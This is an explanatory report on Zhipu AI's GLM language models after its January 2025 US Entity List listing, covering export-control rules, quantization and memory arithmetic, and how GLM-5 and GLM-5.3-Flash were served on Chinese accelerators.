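# Zhipu's GLM models on Chinese AI chips after the US Entity List designation

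## The January 2025 listing and what it forbids

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models called GLM, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since 2025 it has called itself Z.ai outside China. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it items covered by US export rules. Zhipu has since adapted its models to chips from several Chinese designers, and in August 2026 it served one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, using only Chinese chips. Its experience bears on how much export controls slow a Chinese AI developer and how far Chinese chips can replace American ones.

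Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019, according to TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025), and turned to language models the following year. It became known for GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with over 100 billion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, ran on a single graphics processor. Zhipu releases many of its models with open weights, which anyone may download and run, so a chipmaker can start work on a GLM model without waiting for a contract. The company's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The sale raised about HK$5 billion before costs, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

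### What a model needs from a chip

An accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend is a prominent Chinese line. Here, a "Chinese chip" means one designed by a Chinese company, regardless of where it was made.

To train a large model, thousands of chips process text, measure the errors in the model's predictions and adjust its weights. They exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model for users. A company can divide that work among many small groups of chips that hardly need to communicate, so a fault disables only one group. A chip can therefore be good enough to serve a model long before it is good enough to train a large one.

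The memory a model needs depends on the number format used to store its weights. BF16 and FP8 are floating-point formats that use 16 and 8 bits per number, while INT8 and INT4 are integer formats that use 8 and 4. GLM-4.5, Zhipu's flagship of July 2025, has 355 billion parameters, which take up 710 gigabytes in BF16, 355 in FP8 or INT8, and about 178 in INT4. Nvidia's H200 accelerator holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone takes six H200s in BF16 and two in INT4.

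Quantization converts a model's numbers to fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. In the simplest scheme, an engineer picks a step size, divides each weight by it and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, INT8 (which reaches 127) allows a step of about 0.0055, while INT4 (which reaches 7) needs a step of 0.1. A weight of 0.04 is almost unchanged in INT8 but becomes zero in INT4. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the values a model computes as it runs), and W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

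Recent GLM models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks. GLM-4.5 uses about 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all 355 billion must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active weights from memory again for each token. At 8 bits each, 32 billion active parameters take up 32 gigabytes. The H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, which allows at most 150 such fetches a second. Operators get around this limit by decoding for many users at once, so that one fetch serves several requests.

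The model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token, called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. A model with 90 layers, each storing 8 pairs of 128-number vectors per token, needs 2 × 90 × 8 × 128 numbers for each token, or about 0.37 megabytes in BF16. A 100,000-token text therefore takes about 37 gigabytes for a single user. This is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory mounted beside the accelerator, so often limits inference, and why the United States controls HBM as well as processors.

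### The rule of 16 January 2025

The rule took effect on the day the Federal Register (2025) published it. It lists the parent, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine related companies: Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology, Beijing Zhipu Future Technology, Beijing Zhipu Linghang Technology, Beijing Zhipu Qingyan Technology, Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang Technology, Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology, Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu Technology and Shenzhen Zhipu Future Technology. The rule also lists an eleventh company, a Beijing lithography firm with no stated link to Zhipu.

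The stated reason for listing the ten companies is that they advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Suppliers need a licence to provide them with any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rulebook for commercial goods with possible military uses. Licensing officers start from a presumption of denial. The committee that decides on listings, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

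A listing must rest on "specific and articulable facts", but the published rule gives none about Zhipu and names no military customer, project or contract. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the list a tool to "shape behavior" in the bureau's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The Wire China pointed out that Zhipu was the first of China's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) to be listed.

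Zhipu replied within hours that it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, which it said "lacks a factual basis", and that it expected no substantial impact. *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (Report, 2025) relayed these remarks from the South China Morning Post. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the company added on WeChat that it had all the core technology it needed to develop AI models. That may well be true of its algorithms and staff, but it does not address hardware, which is where a listing would hurt. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge the military allegation.

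### What the listing adds, and what it leaves open

Even before January 2025, Zhipu could not freely buy the best American accelerators. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the announcement of a chip rule issued alongside the listing, lists three earlier rounds of controls on China as a whole, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Those rules set performance thresholds below which trade stayed open, and Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker accelerator for the Chinese market, to stay under them. In January 2025 most Chinese companies could still buy an H20 without a licence, but Zhipu no longer could. It also lost ready access to ordinary processors, network equipment and spare parts that fell under the EAR.

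The main legal question is what "subject to the EAR" covers. The phrase includes goods in or from the United States and foreign goods with certain controlled American content. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that it also includes some goods made entirely abroad, if they are the direct product of certain American technology or are made with equipment that is itself such a product. Lawyers call this last provision the foreign direct product rule. It has several versions, some of which apply to types of goods and others only to companies whose Entity List entry carries a particular footnote.

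Footnote 1, which Huawei's entry carries, can extend US licence requirements to foreign-made goods. BIS (2026) announced that the German manufacturer Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei without a licence. Lingyi iTech (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, had to trace the software and technology behind its products because some of its customers' entries carry the same footnote. The US added two more foreign direct product rules in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

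Zhipu's ten entries in the Federal Register have no footnote and cite only section 744.11, the general provision. A foreign supplier can therefore sell Zhipu many goods that it could not sell Huawei. However, a separate foreign direct product rule covers advanced computing chips by type and applies worldwide, so a top Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan still needs a licence.

Three other sources of computing power stayed open in January 2025.

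The rule governs exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and does not require Zhipu to return hardware it already had. Goods already in transit on 16 January could still be delivered until 18 February. However, each new delivery of replacement parts or unpublished software needs its own licence, so any American cluster Zhipu has becomes harder to maintain as it ages.

Zhipu could also rent computing capacity from cloud companies whose chips had arrived lawfully. The listing applies when a listed company is a party to the export or transfer of an item, and BIS had long treated remote computing as a service because the hardware stays with its owner.

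The US foreign direct product rules may cover even a sale of Chinese chips between two Beijing companies, because Chinese designers use American design software and Chinese factories use American equipment. But US controls restrict the making of those chips much more than Zhipu's purchase of them.

A lesser issue was whether the restrictions also covered subsidiaries outside the ten listed entities. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). BIS suspended the change for a year that November, according to headlines on the legal site Mondaq, so the suspension was due to end in November 2026 unless Washington extended it.

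### US chip policy since the listing

The US government has changed its policy on chip exports to China several times since. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence. In July it promised to grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the far stronger H200 to vetted buyers in China in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming denial.

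None of this helped Zhipu much, because the Entity List requirement applies on top of the chip rules and keeps its own presumption of denial. Sales to other Chinese buyers have also been small. Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that Nvidia's forecast of November 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

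US policy on Chinese chips hardened in May 2025, when BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese accelerators were probably designed or made with American software or equipment, and that someone had probably broken US rules in the process. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item while knowing of such a violation. BIS first announced that using these chips "anywhere in the world" broke US law, then withdrew the phrase and warned of a risk of violation instead. Zhipu's use of Ascend chips may therefore be unlawful under American rules, but BIS has little power over a Beijing company that runs Huawei hardware in China and is already on the Entity List. The guidance threatens foreign partners more, because they have American business to lose.

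The US next restricted the rental of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them, counted across linked sites, which is a small number for a developer of large models. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

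The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access deals contestable. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

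Zhipu remained on the US screening list on 29 April 2026, according to *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* (2026), a record compiled from government data. Under the rules as of December 2026, Zhipu has no realistic prospect of a licence for Nvidia accelerators, and it can rent American chips abroad on a large scale only if someone else obtains a licence. It can still rent from Chinese cloud companies, whose supply of new American chips also requires a licence, and it can use Chinese chips.

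### What Zhipu told investors

In disclosures to investors required before its Hong Kong offering, Zhipu said that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR from 2022 to mid-2025, and that its Entity List designation had done no material harm to its business. Its directors expected none in the near future, assuming the United States did not expand the restrictions.

The first statement cannot mean that the models were developed without American chips, because Tsinghua and Zhipu trained GLM-130B on Nvidia A100 accelerators in 2022, within the period in question. More likely it is a lawyer's statement about what the company itself bought or held, which would leave out machines that belonged to its suppliers. The directors' assumption held for less than a year after the shares began trading. The November 2026 rule is an expansion of this kind, though its effect on Zhipu depends on how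 much computing the company rents abroad.

Zhipu's disclosed suppliers suggest that the amount was small. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, found that some of the company's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 came from computing hardware sellers. By 2025 all five of its biggest suppliers were cloud providers, and every cloud supplier it disclosed was Chinese. A Chinese provider may run Nvidia chips, Ascend chips or both, so its nationality does not establish which it uses.

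Zhipu's accounts show the same move from equipment to services. In 2024 it obtained computing power mainly by leasing equipment, which it booked as capital expenditure. In 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service, and capital expenditure fell from RMB462.3 million to RMB74.7 million. The change would make legal sense for a company on the Entity List, because leasing an American server can count as a transfer that needs a licence, while buying time on one does not. But Zhipu described the change as a flexible response to fast-growing demand, and many companies that are not under sanctions make the same choice.

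Computing is a heavy cost for Zhipu. The company spent RMB3,180 million on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue of RMB724 million, and named staff costs and fees to outside computing suppliers as the two main reasons this spending rose. Its cost of sales tripled to RMB428 million, also largely because of computing fees. Zhipu lost RMB4,718 million that year and lists dependence on third-party computing among its principal risks.

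There is little sign that the listing drove customers away. Shortly after the listing, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and to work with foreign partners, but Zhipu's revenue more than doubled that year. Sales of models installed on customers' own premises in Malaysia and Singapore reached RMB17.9 million in the first half of 2025, up from RMB1.1 million in all of 2024. The Entity List restricts what others may send to Zhipu but does not limit what Zhipu sells.

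Supply has been the harder problem. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that it was short of computing power from February 2026, and that demand still exceeded supply after it raised the price of access to its models by 83%. It also told shareholders that it was exploring revenue-sharing deals with computing platforms overseas. The November rule would cover such deals if the platforms use American chips on a large scale. The company's main response to the shortage was to spend more on "Day 0" adaptation, which means preparing a new model to run on Chinese chips on the day of its release. Zhipu began this kind of work in 2025 with GLM-4.6.

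## Fitting GLM-4.6 and GLM-5 onto Chinese chips

When Zhipu released GLM-4.6 at the end of September 2025, it announced support for chips from the Chinese designers Cambricon and Moore Threads. KrASIA's *Z.ai releases open-source GLM-4.6* described the Cambricon work as the first to combine FP8 and INT4 quantization on that company's chips. On Moore Threads GPUs, the model ran in native FP8 through vLLM, an open-source inference engine that loads a model, groups users' requests and runs them on the accelerators. In native FP8, the chip multiplies FP8 numbers directly instead of expanding them to 16 bits first, which saves time as well as memory.

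KrASIA's notice doesn't name any chip models or give figures for speed, cost or accuracy. It is evidence that GLM-4.6 ran on both makers' chips, but not that it ran well or cheaply.

Developers who publish as Ascend-SACT gave more detail for Huawei's Ascend chips. Their *GLM-4.5-w8a8* explains how to run GLM-4.5 in W8A8 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and *GLM-4.6-w8a8量化* does the same for GLM-4.6 with up to 198,000 tokens. Each set-up uses 16 Ascend processors. Both models have 160 experts (the sub-networks in a mixture of experts). Version 8.2 of CANN, Huawei's software layer for Ascend, could not handle that many, so users had to install an early test release of version 8.3.

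Some "adaptations" fall short of a working service. In *zai-org/GLM-4.7-FP8 on vLLM-Ascend*, the user weixin_44322234 concluded that GLM-4.7, a later model, needed no code changes to run on Ascend, but had not yet tested it end to end on a multi-chip server.

### Why the experts go to 4 bits

On Cambricon chips, GLM-4.6 probably used INT4 for its experts, though KrASIA does not specify which parts used it. Intel published a version of GLM-4.6 with the experts in INT4 and the other layers at 8 bits, and Zhipu later used the same split of precisions for GLM-5 on Huawei's chips.

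The experts are the obvious place to save memory because they hold nearly all the weights. GLM-4.6 has 355 billion parameters, so E + R = 355, where E is the number of parameters in the experts and R is the rest, both in billions. weixin_44322234 lists GLM-4.7 as using 8 of its 160 experts for each token. If GLM-4.6 does the same, its 32 billion active parameters give E/20 + R = 32. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 0.95E = 323, so E is about 340 and R about 15. On this estimate the experts hold 96% of the weights.

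The experts take up 170 gigabytes at 4 bits, and everything else takes up 15 gigabytes at 8 bits. The total of 185 gigabytes is only slightly more than the 178 needed with everything in INT4.

Rounding also tends to do less harm in the experts than in the attention layers. The model adds up the outputs of eight experts for each token, so their rounding errors partly cancel, and a badly rounded expert affects only the tokens sent to it. Every token passes through the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, so an error there can bring in the wrong part of the text. This is a reason to expect a small loss of accuracy, but only a benchmark of the converted model can confirm it.

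These sums are a minimum. Intel's version has a separate step size for each group of 128 weights, and if each step size takes 16 bits, the step sizes add about 5 gigabytes across the experts. The KV cache and working memory also take up space. vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-4.6* recommends four to eight Nvidia H200s for the FP8 version, although three could hold the weights.

### GLM-5 on a Huawei server

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, and 256 experts. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, lists seven Chinese chip platforms they adapted the model to: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Moore Threads announced that it had GLM-5 running in native FP8 on its MTT S5000 card on the day of release, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's thread MTT S5000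 pioneered the adaptation of GLM-5* (2026).

The report's chapter on Chinese chips covers inference, not training, and its only detailed example is a Huawei Ascend server, the Atlas 800T A3. According to Huawei's *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD*, the server contains eight modules, each with two Ascend processors. vLLM's *GLM-5 与 GLM-5.1*, a guide to running the model on Ascend, lists 128 gigabytes of memory per module for the Atlas 800 A3 line, so a server has 1,024 gigabytes.

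Zhipu used W8A8 for the attention and dense layers and W4A8 for the experts. The 8-bit format is INT8, whereas Zhipu's own release uses FP8, probably because of limits in Huawei's hardware. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910C*, a specification sheet for an Ascend module with the same 128 gigabytes of memory, lists FP8 as unsupported. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* shows that the newer 950DT chips support it.

If GLM-5 also uses eight experts per token, the same calculation as before puts about 727 billion parameters in the experts and 17 billion elsewhere. The weights alone then need the following memory:

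| Number format | GLM-4.6 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 710 GB | 1,488 GB |
| All 8-bit | 355 GB | 744 GB |
| 4-bit experts, the rest 8-bit | 185 GB | 381 GB |
| All INT4 | 178 GB | 372 GB |

Storing GLM-5's experts in 4 bits leaves more room for the KV cache on a single Atlas server. Zhipu presented the 4-bit experts as the way to fit the model onto one server, but the 8-bit weights would also fit, with 280 gigabytes to spare, and vLLM lists both versions for one machine.

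Measurements on Nvidia hardware help show how much room that is. The cloud company Vultr ran GLM-5 in FP8 on eight B200 GPUs. The weights took 89.43 GiB on each GPU, or 768 gigabytes in total, close to the sum above. Each GPU had another 64.49 GiB for the KV cache, enough for 691,392 tokens, or 0.1 megabytes per token. For each token, GLM-5 stores a compressed cache of 576 numbers per layer, or 0.09 megabytes over 80 layers at 16 bits. The close match implies that every GPU kept its own copy of the whole cache.

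This estimate assumes that the Ascend processors do the same. vLLM's settings for one server spread the model over all 16 processors and use up to 95% of the memory, or about 61 of each processor's 64 gigabytes. The 8-bit weights take 46.5 of those gigabytes, leaving room for roughly 140,000 tokens of cache. With 4-bit experts, the weights take 24 gigabytes, leaving room for about 370,000 tokens. GLM-5 accepts texts of up to about 200,000 tokens, so on this estimate only the 4-bit version could handle one at full length. vLLM also recommends W4A8 for texts of that length, to leave more memory for the cache.

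The 8-bit weights do not fit on the older Atlas 800 A2, which has 512 gigabytes of memory. vLLM's settings for one such server use the 4-bit version and limit texts to 32,768 tokens and requests to eight at a time.

The 4-bit experts reduce memory reads during decode by less than they reduce storage. Each token uses about 23 billion expert parameters and 17 billion others, so for a single user the chips read about 29 gigabytes per token instead of 40. With many users at once, their tokens together use most of the experts, and the reduction is closer to half.

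### Keeping the rounded model accurate and fast

Outliers are the main obstacle to quantizing activations. One very large value forces a large step size on all the others in its group, so the small ones lose most of their detail. To suppress outliers, Zhipu used QuaRot, a published method that rotates the activations before rounding them. It multiplies a vector of activations x by a matrix Q that preserves the vector's length, and builds the reverse rotation Qᵀ into the weights W in advance. Apart from rounding error, the result is unchanged, because (xQ)(QᵀW) = xW.

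For example, a simple rotation turns the four activations 8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 into 4.4, 3.8, 4.0 and 3.8. The largest value almost halves, so the INT8 step size falls from 0.063 to 0.035. In a list of thousands of numbers, the rotation can spread one outlier much more thinly.

Zhipu also prepared the model for INT4 through quantization-aware training, which applied INT4 rounding to the weights during fine-tuning so that training could compensate for the errors. The *GLM-5* report describes the loss of accuracy on Ascend as insignificant, but its chapter on Chinese chips includes no benchmark scores for the converted model. The report's main results compare GLM-5 with rival models and do not include a comparison between the Ascend version and the original.

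Running the models fast required new kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator. When an operation takes several kernels, each may write its results to memory for the next to read back. A fused kernel does the steps together and avoids much of this reading and writing.

GLM-5 needed special kernels because it uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In this design, a small indexer scores the earlier tokens, and full attention covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. The Lightning Indexer kernel combines scoring and selection. Sparse Flash Attention fetches the selected tokens from the KV cache while it computes attention over them. MLAPO merges 13 small preparatory operations into one and splits the work between the Ascend chip's matrix unit and its vector unit, which handles simpler arithmetic.

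However, vLLM warns that MLAPO may not benefit the 4-bit version (W4A8). MLAPO is recommended for W8A8, where it speeds up decode but uses extra memory. An operator may therefore be unable to combine all of the report's memory savings with all of its speed gains.

Zhipu also changed the scheduling in vLLM and a second inference engine, SGLang. While one token's result travels from the accelerator to the server's main processor, the software prepares the next step. It keeps the cache for text that several requests share, and can move some of that cache to ordinary server memory. A method called FlashComm breaks up the exchanges between processors so that they overlap with computation. Multi-token prediction drafts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them together.

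### The claim of parity with foreign hardware

The chapter ends with its boldest claim, that GLM-5 on a single Chinese node (one server) performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves deployment costs for long texts. It does not name the GPUs, make clear how large the foreign system is, or give the request load, text length, response time or price.

The phrase literally means two GPUs. It would be a weak result if a server of 16 Ascend processors only matched the performance of two GPUs. The comparison would also be odd, because two H200s have 282 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little to hold even the 4-bit version of GLM-5.

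If Zhipu meant two servers full of GPUs, parity would be impressive, but the foreign system may have been larger than it needed to be. According to vLLM's *GLM 5*, one server with eight H200s or eight 141-gigabyte H20s can run the model in FP8. Only the BF16 version, at 1,488 gigabytes, exceeds such a server's 1,128 gigabytes of memory. If Zhipu compared a 4-bit model on one Chinese server with a BF16 model on two Nvidia servers, much of the saving in hardware came from the number format, and Nvidia's customers could get that saving too. Without the details, the claim is not evidence that Ascend servers match Nvidia's on speed or cost.

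A test on Nvidia hardware shows what evidence such a claim would need. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes how DaoCloud engineers served a later model, GLM-5.2, in a 4-bit format on 24 Nvidia B300 GPUs. They set limits of an average of 2.5 seconds before the first token and 20 milliseconds for each token after that, and measured throughput for inputs from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At first the system took nearly 40 milliseconds per token on 16,000-token inputs, almost twice the limit, so large models need careful tuning on Nvidia chips too.

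### Measurements on Chinese chips

Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) describes a test of GLM-5.2 in FP8 on six servers with eight S5000 cards each. Two servers handled prefill and four handled decode. With inputs of 64,000 tokens, each prefill server processed 95,920 tokens a second, and half of the requests received their first token within six seconds. With inputs of 400,000 tokens, the prefill rate per server fell to 44,206 tokens a second.

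Moore Threads set up the test so that 90% of the input was already in the cache from earlier requests, and it counted those tokens in the headline rate. Each server computed only about 9,600 new tokens a second. The setup reasonably models a coding assistant, which repeatedly sends much the same text, but the headline rate overstates the speed for a new document.

The test also stopped after one output token, so it did not measure sustained decode, the stage that depends most on memory bandwidth. For decode, Moore Threads proposes a different GPU with high memory bandwidth. It does not name the GPU, but a diagram labels it as running CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Zhipu would need a US licence to buy Nvidia GPUs. Moore Threads also estimates that a fully used server handling a mix of text lengths could bring in about RMB564,000 a month at Zhipu's prices, before the cost of hardware,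 power and operations.

There is less evidence on accuracy. FlagOS, an open-source project that ports models to many makers' chips, ran GLM-5.2 on two eight-card S5000 servers. The model scored 67.2 on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, against 69.2 on Nvidia hardware. FlagOS gives no margin of error, so the gap could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, FlagOS lists 85.85 for Nvidia and marks the Moore Threads result as still under evaluation.

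*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is an independent account of the practical difficulties of using Huawei's chips. It covers serving two versions of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on one server with 16 Ascend processors of 64 gigabytes each, the same number of processors and memory as the Atlas 800T A3. Like GLM-5, the model uses a mixture of experts, DeepSeek Sparse Attention and multi-token prediction.

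One version, in W8A8, took about 300 gigabytes and was used to grade the answers of twenty language models to tens of thousands of questions each. The other, in BF16, took about 540 gigabytes and could also process images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM's Ascend plugin to get the models running correctly. One fault corrupted the output without a crash, and others appeared only when real requests arrived, after a start-up that looked normal.

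Under sustained load, the processors sometimes failed with memory-address errors that crashed the service. Yu added a monitoring program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. Throughput of the W8A8 version peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, total throughput dropped, dozens of requests were waiting, and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

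Yu also switched off FlashComm for the image model, because it conflicted with how the model takes in images, and found that the W8A8 version was safest to run without multi-token prediction. Zhipu credits both features with speeding up GLM-5. Both versions eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and matched or exceeded the reference scores from its original software.

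Yu's study has no controlled comparison with GPUs, so it does not establish how much slower Ascend is than Nvidia. It covers one server and models deliberately chosen for their difficulty, and Yu treats the throughput figures as rough observations. Yu used version 0.13 of the Ascend plugin, while GLM-5 support began with version 0.17. Later releases may have fixed many of the faults. Zhipu also had Huawei's cooperation, which most users lack.

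Newer software has not removed the underlying difficulty, which Yu attributes mainly to untested combinations of features. vLLM's guide to GLM-5 uses version 0.23 and still lists several conflicts. For example, one option for speeding up communication between experts does not work with multi-token prediction. Yu concludes that the main cost of using these chips is engineering work rather than hardware, and that users must repeat some of that work with every software update. Zhipu and its partners face this work on seven platforms whenever a new GLM model changes the design.

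## Serving GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips

The published tests of GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 on Chinese chips covered a few servers at most. A far larger trial began on 20 August 2026, when a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, which forwards programmers' requests to many companies' models, and on OpenCode, a coding assistant. Zhipu did not at first identify itself as the developer. It had previewed GLM-5 in the same way in February, as Pony Alpha.

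OpenCode offered Ox Alpha free for a week with almost no usage limit. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*, OpenCode also announced that the model's provider had prepared capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. By 25 August the model had processed 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, twice as many as the runner-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. OpenRouter counts usage over seven days, but Ox Alpha had been available for only six. Zhipu's charts show another 43 trillion tokens on OpenCode, for a total of 66.2 trillion.

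On the evening of 26 August, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was its new model GLM-5.3-Flash. It announced on WeChat that Chinese chips had handled all the test traffic, as Eastmoney's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026) reported. The announcement covered inference, not which chips trained the model. OpenRouter's figures support the volume of traffic, but users cannot see which chips produce their answers, so the only evidence for the hardware claim is Zhipu's own statement.

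### Tens of thousands of chips, or 100,000

In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, its documentation for the model, Zhipu described serving it on "tens of thousands of domestically developed accelerators". On launch night, LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* reported, without naming a source, that Zhipu had used more than 100,000 chips. The next morning, 吕 (2026) wrote in *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* that Zhipu had officially confirmed that 100,000 Chinese chips carried all of the model's online traffic. A state news portal repeated the number a day later in *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). In *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验”*, 龙 attributes "more than 100,000" to Zhipu's technical document, but the document's English version gives only "tens of thousands".

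Both figures trace back to Zhipu, which has not explained the difference. Zhipu may have added chips after the test, since the confirmation concerned the newly launched model. The figures may also count different units. A Huawei Ascend module holds two processors, so 50,000 modules could be counted as 100,000 chips. Zhipu declined to comment on LatePost's information that the chips may have come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon.

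### A model designed to be cheap to serve

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active for each token. GLM-5.3, the flagship Zhipu released twelve days earlier, has 744 billion, with 40 billion active. At 8 bits per weight, a chip decoding for a single user reads 18 gigabytes of weights per token with Flash, instead of 40. The full set of Flash weights takes up 320 gigabytes, less than a third of the memory in the 16-processor Atlas server that Zhipu used for GLM-5.

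GLM-5.3-Flash is capable for its size. Zhipu reports that it scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the same score as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Much of the saving on long texts comes from linear attention. A linear attention layer updates a fixed-size summary instead of adding an entry to the KV cache for every token, so its memory use does not grow with the text. But the summary can lose details, such as the exact name of a function 200,000 tokens back. GLM-5.3-Flash therefore also has layers that use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, as GLM-5 does. These layers keep an entry for each token, so they can recover such details. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* counts 34 linear layers and 11 sparse ones.

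Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash's KV cache is 4.4 times smaller than GLM-5.3's and that its attention needs a third of the arithmetic. Most of the cache reduction comes from having fewer layers that store a growing cache. If only 11 of 45 layers do, the average cache per layer falls by a factor of 45/11, or about 4.1. Zhipu also shrinks the index that the sparse layers search by merging every four entries into one.

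The 4.4-fold reduction is an average per layer, and GLM-5.3-Flash also has far fewer layers than GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 has roughly 80 layers, as GLM-5 does, the total cache is nearly 8 times smaller in Flash. A million-token text that took about 92 gigabytes in BF16 would then take about 12. Zhipu concedes that two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, have slightly smaller caches on its per-layer measure.

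All of this would make the model cheaper to run on Nvidia hardware as well.

### The serving system

Zhipu wrote that its Chinese chips mainly lacked memory capacity and bandwidth, especially for texts of up to a million tokens. Its engineers built a dedicated inference engine on top of SGLang and looked for ways to move less data. They quantized the model to W8A8 and stored the cache in a mix of INT8, FP8 and BF16, which allows more precision where rounding does more harm. They split the linear attention layers and the output layer across each server's chips, so that each chip holds and reads only a share. They also saved bandwidth by recomputing some values, since a chip can sometimes recompute a value faster than it can fetch it.

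The use of FP8 is weak evidence that the chips were newer than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which lacks native FP8 arithmetic. The 910C is still possible, because a chip can store numbers in FP8 and convert them to another format before calculating.

Zhipu divided the cluster's chips into three pools, one for encoding images and video, one for prefill and one for decode. An operator can then size each pool to demand, and a long prompt does not delay answers already in progress. Huawei also separates prefill from decode in its newest chips, with the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. The research group Epoch AI expected the 950DT only in the last quarter of 2026, so Zhipu is unlikely to have had many in August.

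An AI agent running on GLM-5.3 helped the engineers write kernels and find bottlenecks, though Zhipu gave no figure for the time saved. If such agents work well, they would reduce the engineering work that Yu identified as the main burden of using these chips.

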